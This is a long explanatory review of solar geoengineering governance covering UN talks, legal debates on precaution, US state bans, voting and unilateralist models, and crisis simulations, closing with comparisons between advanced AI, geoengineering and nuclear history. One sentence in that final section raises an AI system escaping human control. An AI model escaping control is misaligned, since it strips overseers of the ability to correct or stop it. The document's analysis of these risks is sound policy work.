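Nobody proposed a resolution on solar geoengineering when the UN Environment Assembly met in Nairobi in December 2025. The Council of the EU's *Assessment of UNEA-7* lists 11 adopted resolutions, on subjects from coral reefs to the environmental sustainability of AI, and four drafts that their sponsors withdrew. The Assembly next meets in December 2027, and countries have been urged to submit drafts at least ten weeks beforehand. Unless governments use another forum, a third attempt is therefore at least a year away.

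The strongest political opposition to solar geoengineering comes from Africa. In August 2023, the African Ministerial Conference on the Environment called for a global mechanism for non-use. *Statements of Public Agencies*, published by the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaign, quotes a July 2025 text in which the ministers restated their "full rejection" of attempts to promote the technology as a way to mitigate climate change. The campaign's *African Ministers Call for a Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering*, by co-initiator Aarti Gupta, reports that close to 60 countries in the Global South have spoken out against the technology.

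The ministers' position carries weight because they represent many of the people whom climate change and any side effects would hurt most, but it does not mean that everyone in those countries agrees. Several African governments co-sponsored the Swiss proposals, and surveys have found people in the Global South more favourable than people in the Global North. *UNEA-7 and the Quiet Conversation on SRM* (Hassan and Thompson, 2025) describes informal conversations in Nairobi with youth groups and civil society organisations, many of them African. Some wanted a ban or moratorium, while others opposed deployment but wanted to learn more. One representative said, "Not talking about it doesn't stop it from being decided somewhere else." Hassan and Thompson work for DSG, which helps such groups take part in decisions about the technology, so the people they met were probably more interested in discussing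 it than most.

The European Union has also moved towards restricting solar geoengineering. In November 2023 the European Parliament asked the European Commission and member states to initiate a non-use agreement. A year later the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers recommended a Europe-wide moratorium on deployment. They exempted responsible outdoor research and proposed regular reviews, which could end the moratorium if strict conditions on evidence, international governance and public involvement were met.

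In April 2026 the member states' foreign ministers took up part of this advice. The Council of the EU's *Council conclusions on EU Energy and Climate Diplomacy* (2026) calls for a moratorium on deployment, "in line with and reinforcing existing rules", and cites decisions under the CBD and the London treaties. The ministers evidently regard those decisions as rules worth reinforcing, though they are mostly voluntary. The ministers' conclusions are also a political statement and do not make deployment illegal anywhere in the EU.

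The ministers said only that the EU would continue to discuss how to govern research. The Centre for Future Generations' *From moratorium to mandate* supports the statement but warns that a moratorium on deployment should not become one on research. It says the EU has spent less than €7 million on aerosol injection research in more than a decade and cannot detect whether another state is testing the technology. The inability to detect tests matters more for the moratorium, because governments cannot enforce a ban if they don't know when somebody has broken it.

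### Does international law require non-use?

Some legal scholars believe that governments already have a duty to avoid solar geoengineering, whatever they decide at the UN. In November 2026, Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh of the University of Amsterdam and colleagues made this case in the journal Earth System Governance. Several of them belong to the academic initiative for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

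1. States must take due care to prevent serious environmental harm, and precaution is part of that duty.
2. Precaution normally restrains an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable.
3. Only full-scale deployment could provide that evidence for solar geoengineering.
4. Full-scale deployment would impose the very risks that researchers wanted to assess.
5. States should therefore not develop, test outdoors or deploy the technology, though they may continue ordinary climate and atmospheric research.

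An earlier statement that Wewerinke-Singh led for the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaign sets out the legal basis for the first two steps. In 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked due care to the precautionary approach. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice confirmed that precaution guides how states' duties are interpreted, and that the duty to prevent significant environmental harm binds every state. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went furthest by reversing the burden of proof in environmental cases. On that basis, a government wanting to deploy solar geoengineering would have to show that it was safe.

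These opinions make the first step hard to dispute, but the second is less certain. All three are advisory, and nobody had asked the courts whether solar geoengineering was lawful. Only the Inter-American Court reversed the burden of proof, and its opinions mainly concern countries in the Americas.

The third and fourth steps fit the physical evidence on the limits of testing, but the fifth doesn't follow directly from them. They explain why a full-scale trial would be unacceptable, but a balloon carrying a kilogram of chalk poses none of the same risks. To rule out the balloon, Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues also need their slippery-slope argument, for which the evidence is mixed.

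In its statement, the campaign accepts, as Stirling does, that precaution means weighing inaction as well as action, so the costs of going without solar geoengineering should count. It argues that the dangers of warming are a reason to cut emissions and do not justify a second intervention in the climate. This argument is persuasive as long as governments can still cut emissions quickly enough, but it offers little guidance if they have already failed to do so.

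Davies and Vinders reach a different conclusion based on EU law. In *Geoengineering, the Precautionary Principle and the Search for Climate Safety*, they find precautionary arguments both for and against solar geoengineering. In their view, the principle mainly requires decision-makers to review all the relevant science before they choose, and leaves them wide discretion afterwards. They conclude that recent expert reports on the subject failed to apply precaution correctly. According to Alemanno and Sugiyama, Davies and Vinders argue that anyone who says precaution forbids solar geoengineering is relying on some further belief, such as that people should not interfere with nature or that technological solutions to environmental problems usually fail.

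The UN climate convention gives some support to this reading. Its parties agreed to take precautionary measures to prevent the causes of climate change and "mitigate its adverse effects", and not to use scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay. Supporters of research could cite the aim of mitigating adverse effects, while opponents could cite the aim of preventing the causes.

Some lawyers think the duty to prevent harm across borders is a firmer basis for regulation than precaution, because it concerns risks that are already known. Alemanno and Sugiyama describe an analysis by Sulyok, who applies this duty to cases where deploying solar geoengineering harms another country, where research does so, and where failing to deploy it allows climate damage to continue. Because the duty could cover this last case, it does not automatically favour opponents of deployment, and neither does precaution.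 A low-lying island state could argue that a government able to limit warming had a duty to do so, though it would be simpler to argue that the government should have cut its emissions.

Davies and Vinders give the better account of what precaution alone requires. But Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues show that a government would find it hard to justify deployment under current law, because it would have to explain how it had taken due care when it had no way to test the consequences. Until a court hears a case about solar geoengineering, governments can rely on either reading.

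### Bans in the United States

The clearest prohibitions so far come from American states, and many of their supporters were worried about "chemtrails". According to this long-standing conspiracy theory, the white trails behind aircraft are harmful substances that the government or another group is secretly spraying. No such spraying is happening, and the trails are mostly ice, which forms when water vapour from the engines freezes in cold air. Jinnah and Dove conclude that the theory appears to have inspired the wave of state bills that began in 2024.

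Tennessee passed the first of these laws that year. It bans the intentional release of chemicals into the air "with the express purpose of affecting temperature, weather, or the intensity of the sunlight". More than a dozen similar bills appeared in 2024, in states including Illinois, Kentucky, Minnesota and Pennsylvania, but most failed or stalled. In the first months of 2025, legislators introduced bills in 19 states. Florida and Louisiana enacted bans later that year. In Florida, offenders face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000, and public airports must report aircraft carrying equipment for modifying the weather. Louisiana's environment department must keep a record of suspected incidents that residents report.

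Under Tennessee's wording, whether an emission is legal depends on its purpose. An airline may emit sulfur over Nashville because its purpose is transport, but a scientist who released a kilogram of sulfur dioxide there to study how it reflects sunlight might be breaking the law, even though the aircraft had emitted more. The wording sets no minimum quantity, so it treats a small experiment much like deployment. It also gives researchers another reason to avoid the label "geoengineering", as the E-PEACE team did.

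Tennessee's ban should not affect computer modelling or laboratory work, because neither releases anything into the open air. Outdoor research with more than one use is at greater risk. A study of how particles form clouds, for example, can improve weather forecasts and also inform marine cloud brightening. A university's lawyers may advise against such a study if they cannot tell how a prosecutor would describe its purpose. Jinnah and Dove warn that laws like Tennessee's could harm climate science more broadly.

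States can also license weather modification instead of banning it. Texas and Colorado require permits for cloud seeding, in which operators release particles such as silver iodide to encourage rain or snow. This lets officials review the material, the location and the operator's competence before work begins. Florida repealed its licensing law for weather modification when it passed the ban. Federal law requires anyone who tries to modify the weather to report it to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, but the agency does not approve or refuse projects.

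A permit system would suit small experiments better than a ban because it can take account of their size and safety. It would suit deployment less well, because Tennessee could judge whether a balloon was dangerous to people below but has no obvious authority to speak for farmers in India. The bans have a similar weakness, since particles from aircraft that took off in another state would still spread across Tennessee.

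### Principles and codes of conduct

Researchers began writing rules for themselves before most governments took an interest. The best-known are the Oxford Principles, which a group of academics drew up in 2009 for a committee of the UK House of Commons:

1. Governments should regulate geoengineering as a public good.
2. The public should take part in decisions about it.
3. Researchers should disclose their plans and publish their results openly.
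4. Independent bodies should assess the impacts.
5. Governance arrangements should be in place before deployment.

The first principle means that regulation should serve everyone's interests, and it does not exclude companies. Nearly every later expert assessment has repeated the five principles, partly because they are so general. A supporter of deployment and a campaigner for non-use could both accept the fifth, since neither has to say what adequate governance would look like.

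In March 2010, scientists and others met at Asilomar in California, deliberately echoing a 1975 meeting there on genetic engineering. Their report largely followed the Oxford Principles but added that research should involve international cooperation and that large-scale experiments would need new forms of oversight. It also called for repeated independent assessments of progress. The participants did not agree on a pause in experiments.

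The philosophers Stephen Gardiner and Augustin Fragnière thought the Oxford Principles said too little about ethics, especially justice, respect and legitimacy. In 2018 they proposed the Tollgate Principles, so named because geoengineering would have to pass ethical tests before going ahead. Decision-makers must notify and consult the people affected, be accountable across national borders, and respect human rights and other well-founded ethical norms. Supporters must also show that an ethically defensible version of the technology is technically possible in the time available. For example, someone who argues for carefully balanced cooling under fair global control would have to show that governments could deliver it before the emergency it is meant to address.

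Other codes address similar issues. Anna-Maria Hubert published a code of conduct for researchers in 2017, and the American Geophysical Union, a large scientific society, issued an ethical framework in 2024. In 2018 an expert group at the Forum for Climate Engineering Assessment concluded that the time for reports by self-appointed experts, including its own, was over. It wanted public bodies to take up the work and thought they could use existing international institutions rather than create a new one.

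### What the rules have changed

Voluntary principles seem to matter most when a funder makes them conditions of its grants. The UK research councils did this with responsible innovation when they withheld funding for SPICE's balloon test. ARIA's rules on publishing data and obtaining independent assessments closely match the third and fourth Oxford Principles. A team that breaks those rules could lose its funding, a more immediate threat than other scientists' disapproval.

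Researchers whose funders are less demanding can ignore the same principles. The Alameda team kept its plans quiet 15 years after the Oxford group had called for disclosure, and it faced no penalty under any code. Stardust is a test of the first principle. Janos Pasztor advised the company to consider making its intellectual property freely available worldwide, because many people in the field think nobody should privately own such a technology. Stardust told him it did not fundamentally disagree with his recommendations, but by early 2025 it had not said it would give up its exclusive rights.

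The CBD decision has had more effect on diplomacy than on research. British and American scientists kept planning outdoor tests after 2010, and public funders kept supporting the field. But opponents in Africa, the Pacific and Europe can cite an agreed text whenever the subject comes up, and anyone who proposes more permissive language has to justify replacing it. According to the non-use campaign, Pacific island states have persuaded other governments to reaffirm the decision.

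Some of the most practical work has provided money and training instead of rules. The Degrees Initiative, which began in 2010 as a project on research governance, now funds scientists in the Global South to study how solar geoengineering would affect their own regions. By early 2025 it had supported more than 170 researchers in 22 developing countries, who had published 35 articles. Some of these researchers now serve on UN expert panels or advise policymakers, so their governments depend less on American and European research when they negotiate. But research funding in the Global North has also grown, and Jinnah and Dove warn that the gap between North and South could still widen.

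## Models and role-play exercises on who would decide

No treaty in force gives anyone the authority to decide whether to cool the planet, or by how much. Economists and philosophers have built simple models of what could happen if each government made that decision for itself. Other researchers have asked people to play the role of governments and watched them negotiate.

### The free driver

Countries tend to free ride on each other's emissions cuts. Cuts are expensive and benefit every country, so each would rather others paid, and the world does too little. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, describes the opposite problem. If reflecting sunlight is so cheap that the price hardly matters, the country that wants the most cooling can supply it, and every other country has to live with the result. He calls that country the free driver.

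Suppose three countries with equal populations prefer 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 °C of cooling. The first injects enough particles for 0.5 °C, the second adds enough to reach 1.0 °C, and the third adds enough to reach 1.5 °C. The first two could ground their own aircraft, but the third would make up the difference, so the world would still get 1.5 °C of cooling.

One way to measure the harm is to square the gap between what each country wanted and what it got, then add up the squares. At 1.5 °C the gaps are 1.0, 0.5 and 0, so the total is 1.25. At 1.0 °C the total is 0.5.

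Squaring treats too much cooling and too little as equally bad. Weitzman assumes that too much is worse. If a country prefers *x* degrees of cooling and gets *y*, its loss is:

- λ(*y* − *x*) when there is too much cooling
- (1 − λ)(*x* − *y*) when there is too little

He sets λ at 3/4, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. This makes an extra tenth of a degree count three times as much as a missing tenth.

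| Cooling | Sum of squared misses | Sum of Weitzman's losses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 °C | 1.25 | 0.38 |
| 1.0 °C | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 °C (free driver) | 1.25 | 1.13 |

The two measures give different best levels and different answers on whether the free driver does more harm than good. 1.5 °C is much better than no cooling by squared misses but worse by Weitzman's measure.

### A vote on the thermostat

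Weitzman's remedy is a world assembly in which countries have votes in proportion to their populations. Raising the level of cooling takes three-quarters of the votes, while lowering it takes only a quarter. In the example, all three countries would vote to go from no cooling to 0.5 °C. Only two would vote to go on to 1.0 °C, and since two-thirds of the votes is not enough, the assembly stops at 0.5 °C. That is also the level with the smallest total loss on his measure. A simple majority would have chosen 1.0 °C.

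The match arises because a small increase hurts each person who already has enough cooling three times as much as it helps each person who wants more. The increase is worthwhile only if the people who want more outnumber the rest by at least three to one, which is a three-quarters majority. Weitzman proves that the match holds for any λ, provided the required majority equals λ.

The assembly also avoids the circular result that majority voting can produce when countries rank deployment, research and a ban in different orders, because each country has one favourite level and likes other levels less the further they are from it. However, the proof covers only the choice of one level, and a real programme would also have to choose where to inject.

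Weitzman admits that the proposal is almost surely naive. There are few precedents for binding international votes, and he has no good answer to why a country would join. The free driver has the least reason to join, since it would give up its preferred level. The one advantage he sees over an emissions treaty is that countries would not first have to agree on who pays. Population-based votes would also give India and China new power. They have about a third of the world's people, so together they could block any increase or force a cut.

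The assembly would also need to act quickly. Tang and Kemp (2024), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, point out that after a large volcanic eruption, operators of a substantial programme should scale it down within weeks, and might have to increase injections in the opposite hemisphere at the same time. They doubt that slow-moving governments could manage this. A world assembly would probably do no better unless it had delegated the decision in advance.

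### The unilateralist's curse

The three countries in Weitzman's problem want different things, and none of them has made a mistake. A different problem arises when everyone has the same goal but somebody misjudges how to reach it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that if any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step that affects them all, somebody will take it more often than is best. An earlier version, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), describes an imaginary case in which 20 countries can each cool the planet. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead because it thinks cooling would do more good than harm, and the temperature drops by almost 1 °C.

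Suppose the true value of going ahead is −1, so it would do more harm than good. Each actor estimates that value with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1, and goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. That requires an error of more than +1, which has a 16% chance. The most optimistic actor decides for everybody, although none of them is reckless or selfish. With ten actors, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84^10, or 18%, so at least one goes ahead 82% of the time. With 20 actors, the figure is 97%.

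The rule for combining the ten judgements makes a great deal of difference.

| Rule for ten actors | Chance of going ahead if the true value is −1 | Chance of going ahead if the true value is +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 82% | Almost 100% |
| One chosen actor decides | 16% | 84% |
| At least six must agree | 0.2% | 99% |
| They pool their estimates and act on the average | Less than 0.1% | More than 99.9% |
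| All ten must agree | Almost 0% | 18% |

Sharing information works best because independent errors tend to cancel out. The average of ten estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so a harmful project would look good only if the average were off by more than three standard deviations.

Deference means leaving the decision to someone else, whatever your own opinion. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate it with a deliberately silly rule that only the tallest actor may decide. This removes the extra risk of having ten actors, but it wastes what the other nine know. Bostrom and colleagues prefer deferring to existing laws and institutions where these would prevent anyone from acting alone. For solar geoengineering, the nearest candidate is the 2010 biodiversity decision, which is not binding.

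Actors who cannot communicate can still protect themselves by being more cautious. Each should ask what the project would be worth if its own estimate were the most optimistic in the group. If good and bad projects are equally common, the best policy for four actors is to go ahead only when their own estimate is above 1, rather than above 0. In the example with a true value of −1, this cuts the chance that at least one of the four goes ahead from 50% to 9%.

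The last row of the table shows the same curse in reverse, where the most pessimistic actor decides for everybody. This applies to bodies that work by consensus, such as the UN Environment Assembly. Requiring everyone to agree protects very well against harmful projects but also blocks most useful ones.

All these figures depend on the governments' errors being independent. Governments would probably rely on the same few climate models, so a flaw in those models would mislead them all. If they all made exactly the same error, every row of the second column would be 16%. Ten governments would then be no more dangerous than one, and pooling their estimates would not help.

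It is also unclear how often the curse operates in practice. One clear example is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia for sport in 1859 and started a rabbit plague. But *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that even Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support their advice to conform. Another online essay, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, explains that actors who learn from other people's behaviour are less prone to the problem. If many other governments had the aircraft and none had used them, a government could reason that those governments might know something it did not. But they might have held back only because they feared sanctions, in which case their restraint would not be evidence that the project was harmful.

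Better information therefore remedies the curse but not the free-driver problem. A country whose crops are failing may still want 1.5 °C even if it agrees with its neighbours about every fact.

### How many countries could act alone?

Both models assume that several actors could cool the planet on their own. Weitzman thought any determined country with a medium-sized economy could do it for very roughly $8 billion a year if nobody opposed the attempt. Horton and colleagues concluded that only the United States and China could proceed over other countries' objections, but they considered a more demanding case. Their programme would run without interruption, lower the global temperature by 1 °C by the middle of the century, and require a hundred or more specialised aircraft.

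The fleet would probably have to be several times larger than a hundred aircraft, because the Royal Society's figures imply 1,800 flights a day, or 18 for each of the hundred. Douglas MacMartin, an engineer at Cornell University who studies aerosol injection, thought the list of technically capable countries might be too long. In a reply to *New Paper on US, China, and Big Geoengineering*, Horton's announcement of the study, he asked why the list included countries that do not make aircraft engines. He wrote that engines are harder to develop than airframes, and harder to buy from a country that does not want to sell them.

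Money is also an obstacle for smaller actors. AEI's *The promise of geoengineering* quotes an estimate of $18 billion a year for each degree of cooling. At that price, individuals and small states could not afford a programme with a substantial effect, which is consistent with the Salata Institute's report on rogue players.

Reynolds and Wagner, in *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, explore a way around these limits. Campaign groups or individuals could launch large numbers of small high-altitude balloons, perhaps with the quiet support of a government. But if each balloon carried 10 kg of sulfur dioxide, cooling the planet by 1 °C would take at least 800 million balloons a year, or more than two million a day. Even a tenth of that effort would be hard to hide and easy to disrupt. Small groups of enthusiasts could still cause diplomatic trouble with far fewer balloons than they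 would need to change the climate.

With only two capable actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead with the harmful project in the example falls from 82% to 29%. The free-driver problem also shrinks, because a country that wants 1.5 °C but has no fleet cannot impose it. Both problems remain, however, and the number of capable countries could grow. A country that wanted only 0.1 °C of cooling would need a much smaller fleet, and a company selling governments a complete system, as Stardust hopes to, could enable more of them to deploy.

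### Coalitions and counter-measures

Countries that cannot act alone might act together. Weitzman cites a 2013 model by Katharine Ricke, Juan Moreno-Cruz and Ken Caldeira, which found strategic reasons to limit the membership of a geoengineering coalition. In the three-country example, suppose any two countries could manage a programme, and members settle on the average of what they want. The two that prefer 1.0 and 1.5 °C would agree on 1.25 °C. Admitting the third would lower the average to 1.0 °C, so the country that wants the most cooling has a reason to exclude it. The middle country would welcome the newcomer, and the outcome could depend on which of the two supplied the aircraft. Emissions treaties have the opposite problem of persuading countries to join.

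Countries outside a coalition might also fight back by releasing a warming gas, imposing sanctions or attacking the aircraft. Weitzman leaves this out by assuming that reversing someone else's cooling is difficult. He notes that if reversal were free, his model would have no stable outcome, since each country would keep undoing what the others had done.

If a country could reverse some of the cooling, but only at a high cost, its threat to do so might restrain the free driver. At 1.5 °C of cooling, the country that wants 0.5 °C has a squared miss of 1.0. If it could bring cooling back to 0.5 °C at a cost equivalent to 0.4, it would be better off doing so, and its threat would be believable. The free driver might then prefer to settle for 1.0 °C in advance. If the cost were 1.2, the threat would not be believable. Even a believable threat carries a risk, because the free driver might respond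 by releasing more particles, leaving both sides paying to cancel each other out.

Tang and Kemp, like McLaren, object that climate modellers tend to assume careful cooperation. They want modellers to simulate several uncoordinated programmes with different particles and targets, because side effects that look minor in a well-run programme could become serious if rivals overcooled the planet.

### Negotiating in a simulated crisis

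Role-play exercises let people respond in ways that equations don't allow for. ARIA funded a set of these exercises alongside its outdoor research, as part of a project led by the Centre for Future Generations. *Introducing SAFEGEOGOV* describes the project's aims. Danielle Young of the University of Leeds ran three two-day crisis simulations with colleagues from two London universities. The 35 participants were academics, policy experts, practitioners and people from civil society. They played governments and other actors, each with its own aims and red lines, in a world with today's tensions.

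According to ARIA, none of the three groups could agree on a framework for governing stratospheric aerosol injection. Sovereignty and strategic competition drove the talks, rather than concern about the climate. Players representing states exploited the lack of an agreed line between research and deployment to protect experiments at home. The players representing scientists were often overlooked, especially early on, and misinformation spread unchecked. Countries that could not produce or check evidence for themselves negotiated at a disadvantage.

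The most useful result is probably that states in the simulations used the blurred line between research and deployment as a bargaining tool. This suggests that some governments would prefer to leave the line vague, though lawyers usually treat it as a drafting problem.

The failure to agree is less informative. Even if each group had had an even chance of agreeing, all three would have failed one time in eight. The design may also have mattered. BISA's *Exploring failure and frustration* (2026), a conference abstract about the method, explains that most such games steer players towards a best solution, which for solar geoengineering usually means a governance framework. These simulations were open-ended, and one purpose was to find points where governance might fail. They are also limited evidence about real diplomacy, because two days is a very short time to negotiate and no player had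 to explain a failure to voters.

In *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*, Möller and Young argue that an increasingly aggressive international climate calls for a new way of thinking about solar geoengineering. That is a good reason to run simulations about rivalry, but a setting built around present-day tensions was always likely to produce rivalry.

ARIA's programme director, Mark Symes, concluded that evidence alone will not resolve political disagreement, but that decisions will be worse without independent research and monitoring. ARIA funds such research, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The simulations directly support the first claim. The second is plausible, but nobody ran a simulation to test whether the talks would go better if every player had good evidence.

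### Four scenarios for 2036

The same project produced four written scenarios set in 2036. The Centre for Future Generations drew on more than 100 interviews and on workshops with another 130 people. Separately, 22 experts used a structured, software-supported method to identify the most important factors and how they affect one another. All four scenarios assume that emissions stay close to their current path, and each has a counterpart in recent events.

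| Scenario | Closest parallel by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| An international agreement on restraint comes under pressure | EU foreign ministers have called for a moratorium on deployment |
| A company prepares a large outdoor test | Stardust is developing particles to sell to governments |
| Misinformation threatens to destabilise an Arctic research programme | Belief in "chemtrails" appears to have inspired bans in US states |
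| One country accuses another of preparing to alter the atmosphere, and nobody can check | The EU cannot detect whether another state is testing |

The centre also wrote a guide for using the scenarios in workshops. In a robustness test, for example, officials ask how well a proposed rule would work in each of the four scenarios. A rule that requires public funders to obtain consent might work well in the Arctic scenario but do nothing about the company.

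Independent monitoring of the atmosphere passes this test better than most proposals. Governments need it to detect violations if they want a ban, and to measure the results if they favour deployment. In the fourth scenario, monitoring could show that an accusation was false before anyone retaliated. The centre describes monitoring as useful whatever position a country takes, and this conclusion holds whichever scenario is most realistic.

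Another of its observations, that politics may drive decisions more than climate science does, is closer to an assumption. The centre wrote the scenarios because it considered existing analysis politically simplistic, so it built politics into them from the start. The experts' finding about emissions is more surprising. In every deployment scenario they judged defensible, countries were also cutting emissions faster, and the experts did not consider defensible deployment plausible otherwise. Supporters promise to use solar geoengineering only to supplement emissions cuts, and the experts' judgement makes that close to a requirement.

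### Why neither method can forecast what states will do

Economists can compare models of free riding with decades of emissions records, but they have no similar records for free-driver models because no country has ever tried to set the world's temperature. Free-driver models also treat each country as one person with a fixed preference. A real government's preferred amount of cooling might change after a deadly heatwave or an election, and its ministers might disagree about it. The models are good for showing which facts would matter, such as how many countries have the aircraft and how much worse those countries think overcooling is than undercooling.

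Role-play has a different limitation, which is that an academic playing a Chinese or American minister acts on their own idea of how such ministers behave. If the players all think great powers are protective of their sovereignty, the results will reflect that belief. Scenario writers usually acknowledge this. Global Governance Futures (2018), an earlier exercise on geoengineering, described its scenarios as potential histories, not predictions.

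History offers some evidence about real governments, and it is more encouraging than the simulations. Horton and colleagues looked at three Cold War disputes over activities that could damage areas shared by all countries: research in Antarctica, nuclear tests in the atmosphere and experiments in outer space. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals, but they eventually signed treaties on all three. The nuclear test treaty did not bind every country, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

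If the United States and China are the only countries that could cool the planet over others' objections, an understanding between them would matter more than a vote in any assembly. It could prevent a reckless programme, but it could also let them agree on a level of cooling that suited them both and impose it on everyone else.

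## Comparisons drawn between advanced AI and earlier technologies

Horton and colleagues used Cold War treaties to judge how rival powers might handle solar geoengineering. People who write about advanced AI also look to history for guidance. In an early example from 2014, Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge compared AI with geoengineering in a one-page case study for a report by the UK government's chief scientific adviser. The case study accompanied a chapter by Beckstead and Ord (2014), *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, on dangers that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

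Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought geoengineering illustrated extreme technological risk in general, including the risks of AI and synthetic biology. They described five features:

1. The technology may be beneficial but carries a small, hard-to-assess risk of catastrophic side effects.
2. Its effects are global.
3. Once people have started using it, retreat may be difficult or impossible.
4. Once it is available, nobody can avoid a choice, because doing nothing is also a decision.
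5. A single nation, or even a wealthy individual, could decide to use it.

At the time, Beckstead and Ord could still write that general-purpose AI existed only in "very primitive forms". The systems of 2026 provide a better test of the comparison.

### How well the features fit AI in 2026

Catastrophic risk from AI is still hard to assess, although researchers now know that capable general-purpose systems are possible. Beckstead and Ord describe a 2012 survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers. The 29 who replied put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-term outcome at 8%. A panel of leading researchers had been sceptical of such outcomes three years earlier. Beckstead and Ord warned against taking the survey figures at face value, partly because people who build AI are not experts in forecasting its effects on society.

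AI developers have one advantage over geoengineering researchers because they can test a model before releasing it, whereas a full test of aerosol injection would amount to deployment. But tests of one model are weak evidence about a more capable successor. The term "side effects" is also too narrow for AI, since a system can be dangerous when it does exactly what its user wants. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) gives automated cyberattacks and the creation of new pathogens as examples.

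AI shares the global reach of solar geoengineering only in part. A country can block an AI service in a way that it cannot block a change in sunlight, and many of AI's harms are local, such as an employer using a biased system to reject job applicants. But a pandemic engineered with AI's help would cross every border, and an AI system that escaped human control might too. The worst harms from AI could therefore be global even if only one country used the system that caused them.

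Aerosol injection and AI can both lock people in, but in different ways. With aerosol injection, the danger is termination shock, which comes from stopping suddenly. Tang and Kemp conclude that governance would have to be nearly perfect for decades to avoid the worst outcomes. A company can shut down an AI model overnight with no physical equivalent of that shock, although customers who depend on the model may suffer. But the company cannot take back a model after publishing its weights, the numbers from training that are needed to run it, because other people will have copies.

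The claim that these technologies put power in few hands now looks weaker for geoengineering, since later work suggests that no individual could sustain a programme large enough to matter. In AI, only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, which concentrates power. But cheap copies of slightly older models spread power widely, which makes misuse harder to prevent and creates the conditions for the unilateralist's curse.

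It is also unclear who would hold the power. *When the Guardrails Come Off* (Ryan, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI could give a government "a complete list of anyone who disagrees with the government". Anthropic and the US government each tried to limit what the other could do with the company's systems. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused contract language that the Pentagon wanted.

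### Commercial gain and the default option

Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves noted an important difference between geoengineering and some other technologies. Not using geoengineering is feasible, and "perhaps even the default option (at least for the time being)", while short-term benefits and commercial interests push development of the others forward. For those technologies, they thought the task was to find chances to steer development away from catastrophe.

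Because of this difference, if governments do nothing, nobody deploys solar geoengineering, but companies keep building more capable AI systems. A geoengineering non-use agreement would mostly keep things as they are, whereas a moratorium on advanced AI would have to stop work that already employs many people and earns money.

AI and solar geoengineering also differ in how companies can make money from them. A company can charge each customer for using an AI model and cut off anyone who does not pay. A geoengineering company needs governments as customers, because everyone gets the cooler weather whether they pay or not. An AI company that pauses alone may also lose business to its rivals within months, while a country that forgoes solar geoengineering does not yet face losses in any comparable market.

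The contrast is weaker than it was in 2014. Stardust's investors will earn little unless a government deploys the company's particles, so they now have a financial reason to oppose restraint. Rising temperatures could also make non-use harder to defend. Non-use also remains feasible for some applications of AI, especially those nobody depends on yet. For example, governments could agree to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions without shutting down an industry.

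### What nuclear history offers

Nuclear technology is one of the most common comparisons for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, found by searching academic databases and the web. The works cover the early years of atomic research, strategy between rival states, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

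Several comparisons concern secrecy. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing their findings on nuclear fission, and some journals later held papers back. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says this unintentionally alerted Soviet physicists, who took the absence of papers as confirmation that nuclear weapons were possible and pressed Moscow harder to act. Soviet spies then got past the security of the wartime bomb project. Toby Ord, who co-wrote the 2014 chapter, concludes that AI developers should not postpone safety research until just before they build very powerful systems, because rivals would be close behind and little time would remain.

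Other lessons come from attempts to control nuclear technology internationally. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have run all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty was more successful. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that it became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. They infer that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

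The most popular institutional model for governing AI is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Most of the works on this idea that Hatz reviewed stress its limits. Inspectors can measure uranium, but software is easy to copy and changes quickly. Private companies lead AI development, and no event has united governments over the dangers of AI as Hiroshima did over those of nuclear weapons.

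Some researchers propose monitoring the specialised chips used to train advanced models. Chips are physical objects, and few companies can make the best ones, so their supply could be controlled somewhat as uranium is. They are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Controlling chips also matters less once someone has released a trained model, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, a problem with no close parallel in nuclear technology.

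In one study in the review, Stafford and colleagues combined a model of an arms race with a model of competition for patents. They found that investing in safety can sometimes increase overall risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. Moral hazard in solar geoengineering would work in much the same way.

Hatz included only works that engaged with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI. Someone who considered the comparison worthless would have had little reason to write such a work, so the 43 works show how researchers use the analogy, but not how many experts find it useful.

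### Four technologies compared by their features

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares four technologies by the features that affect how governments can control them. "Dual use" here means having both civilian and military uses.

| Technology | Serious dangers | Dual use | Hard for newcomers to develop | Physical parts that governments can control |
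|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
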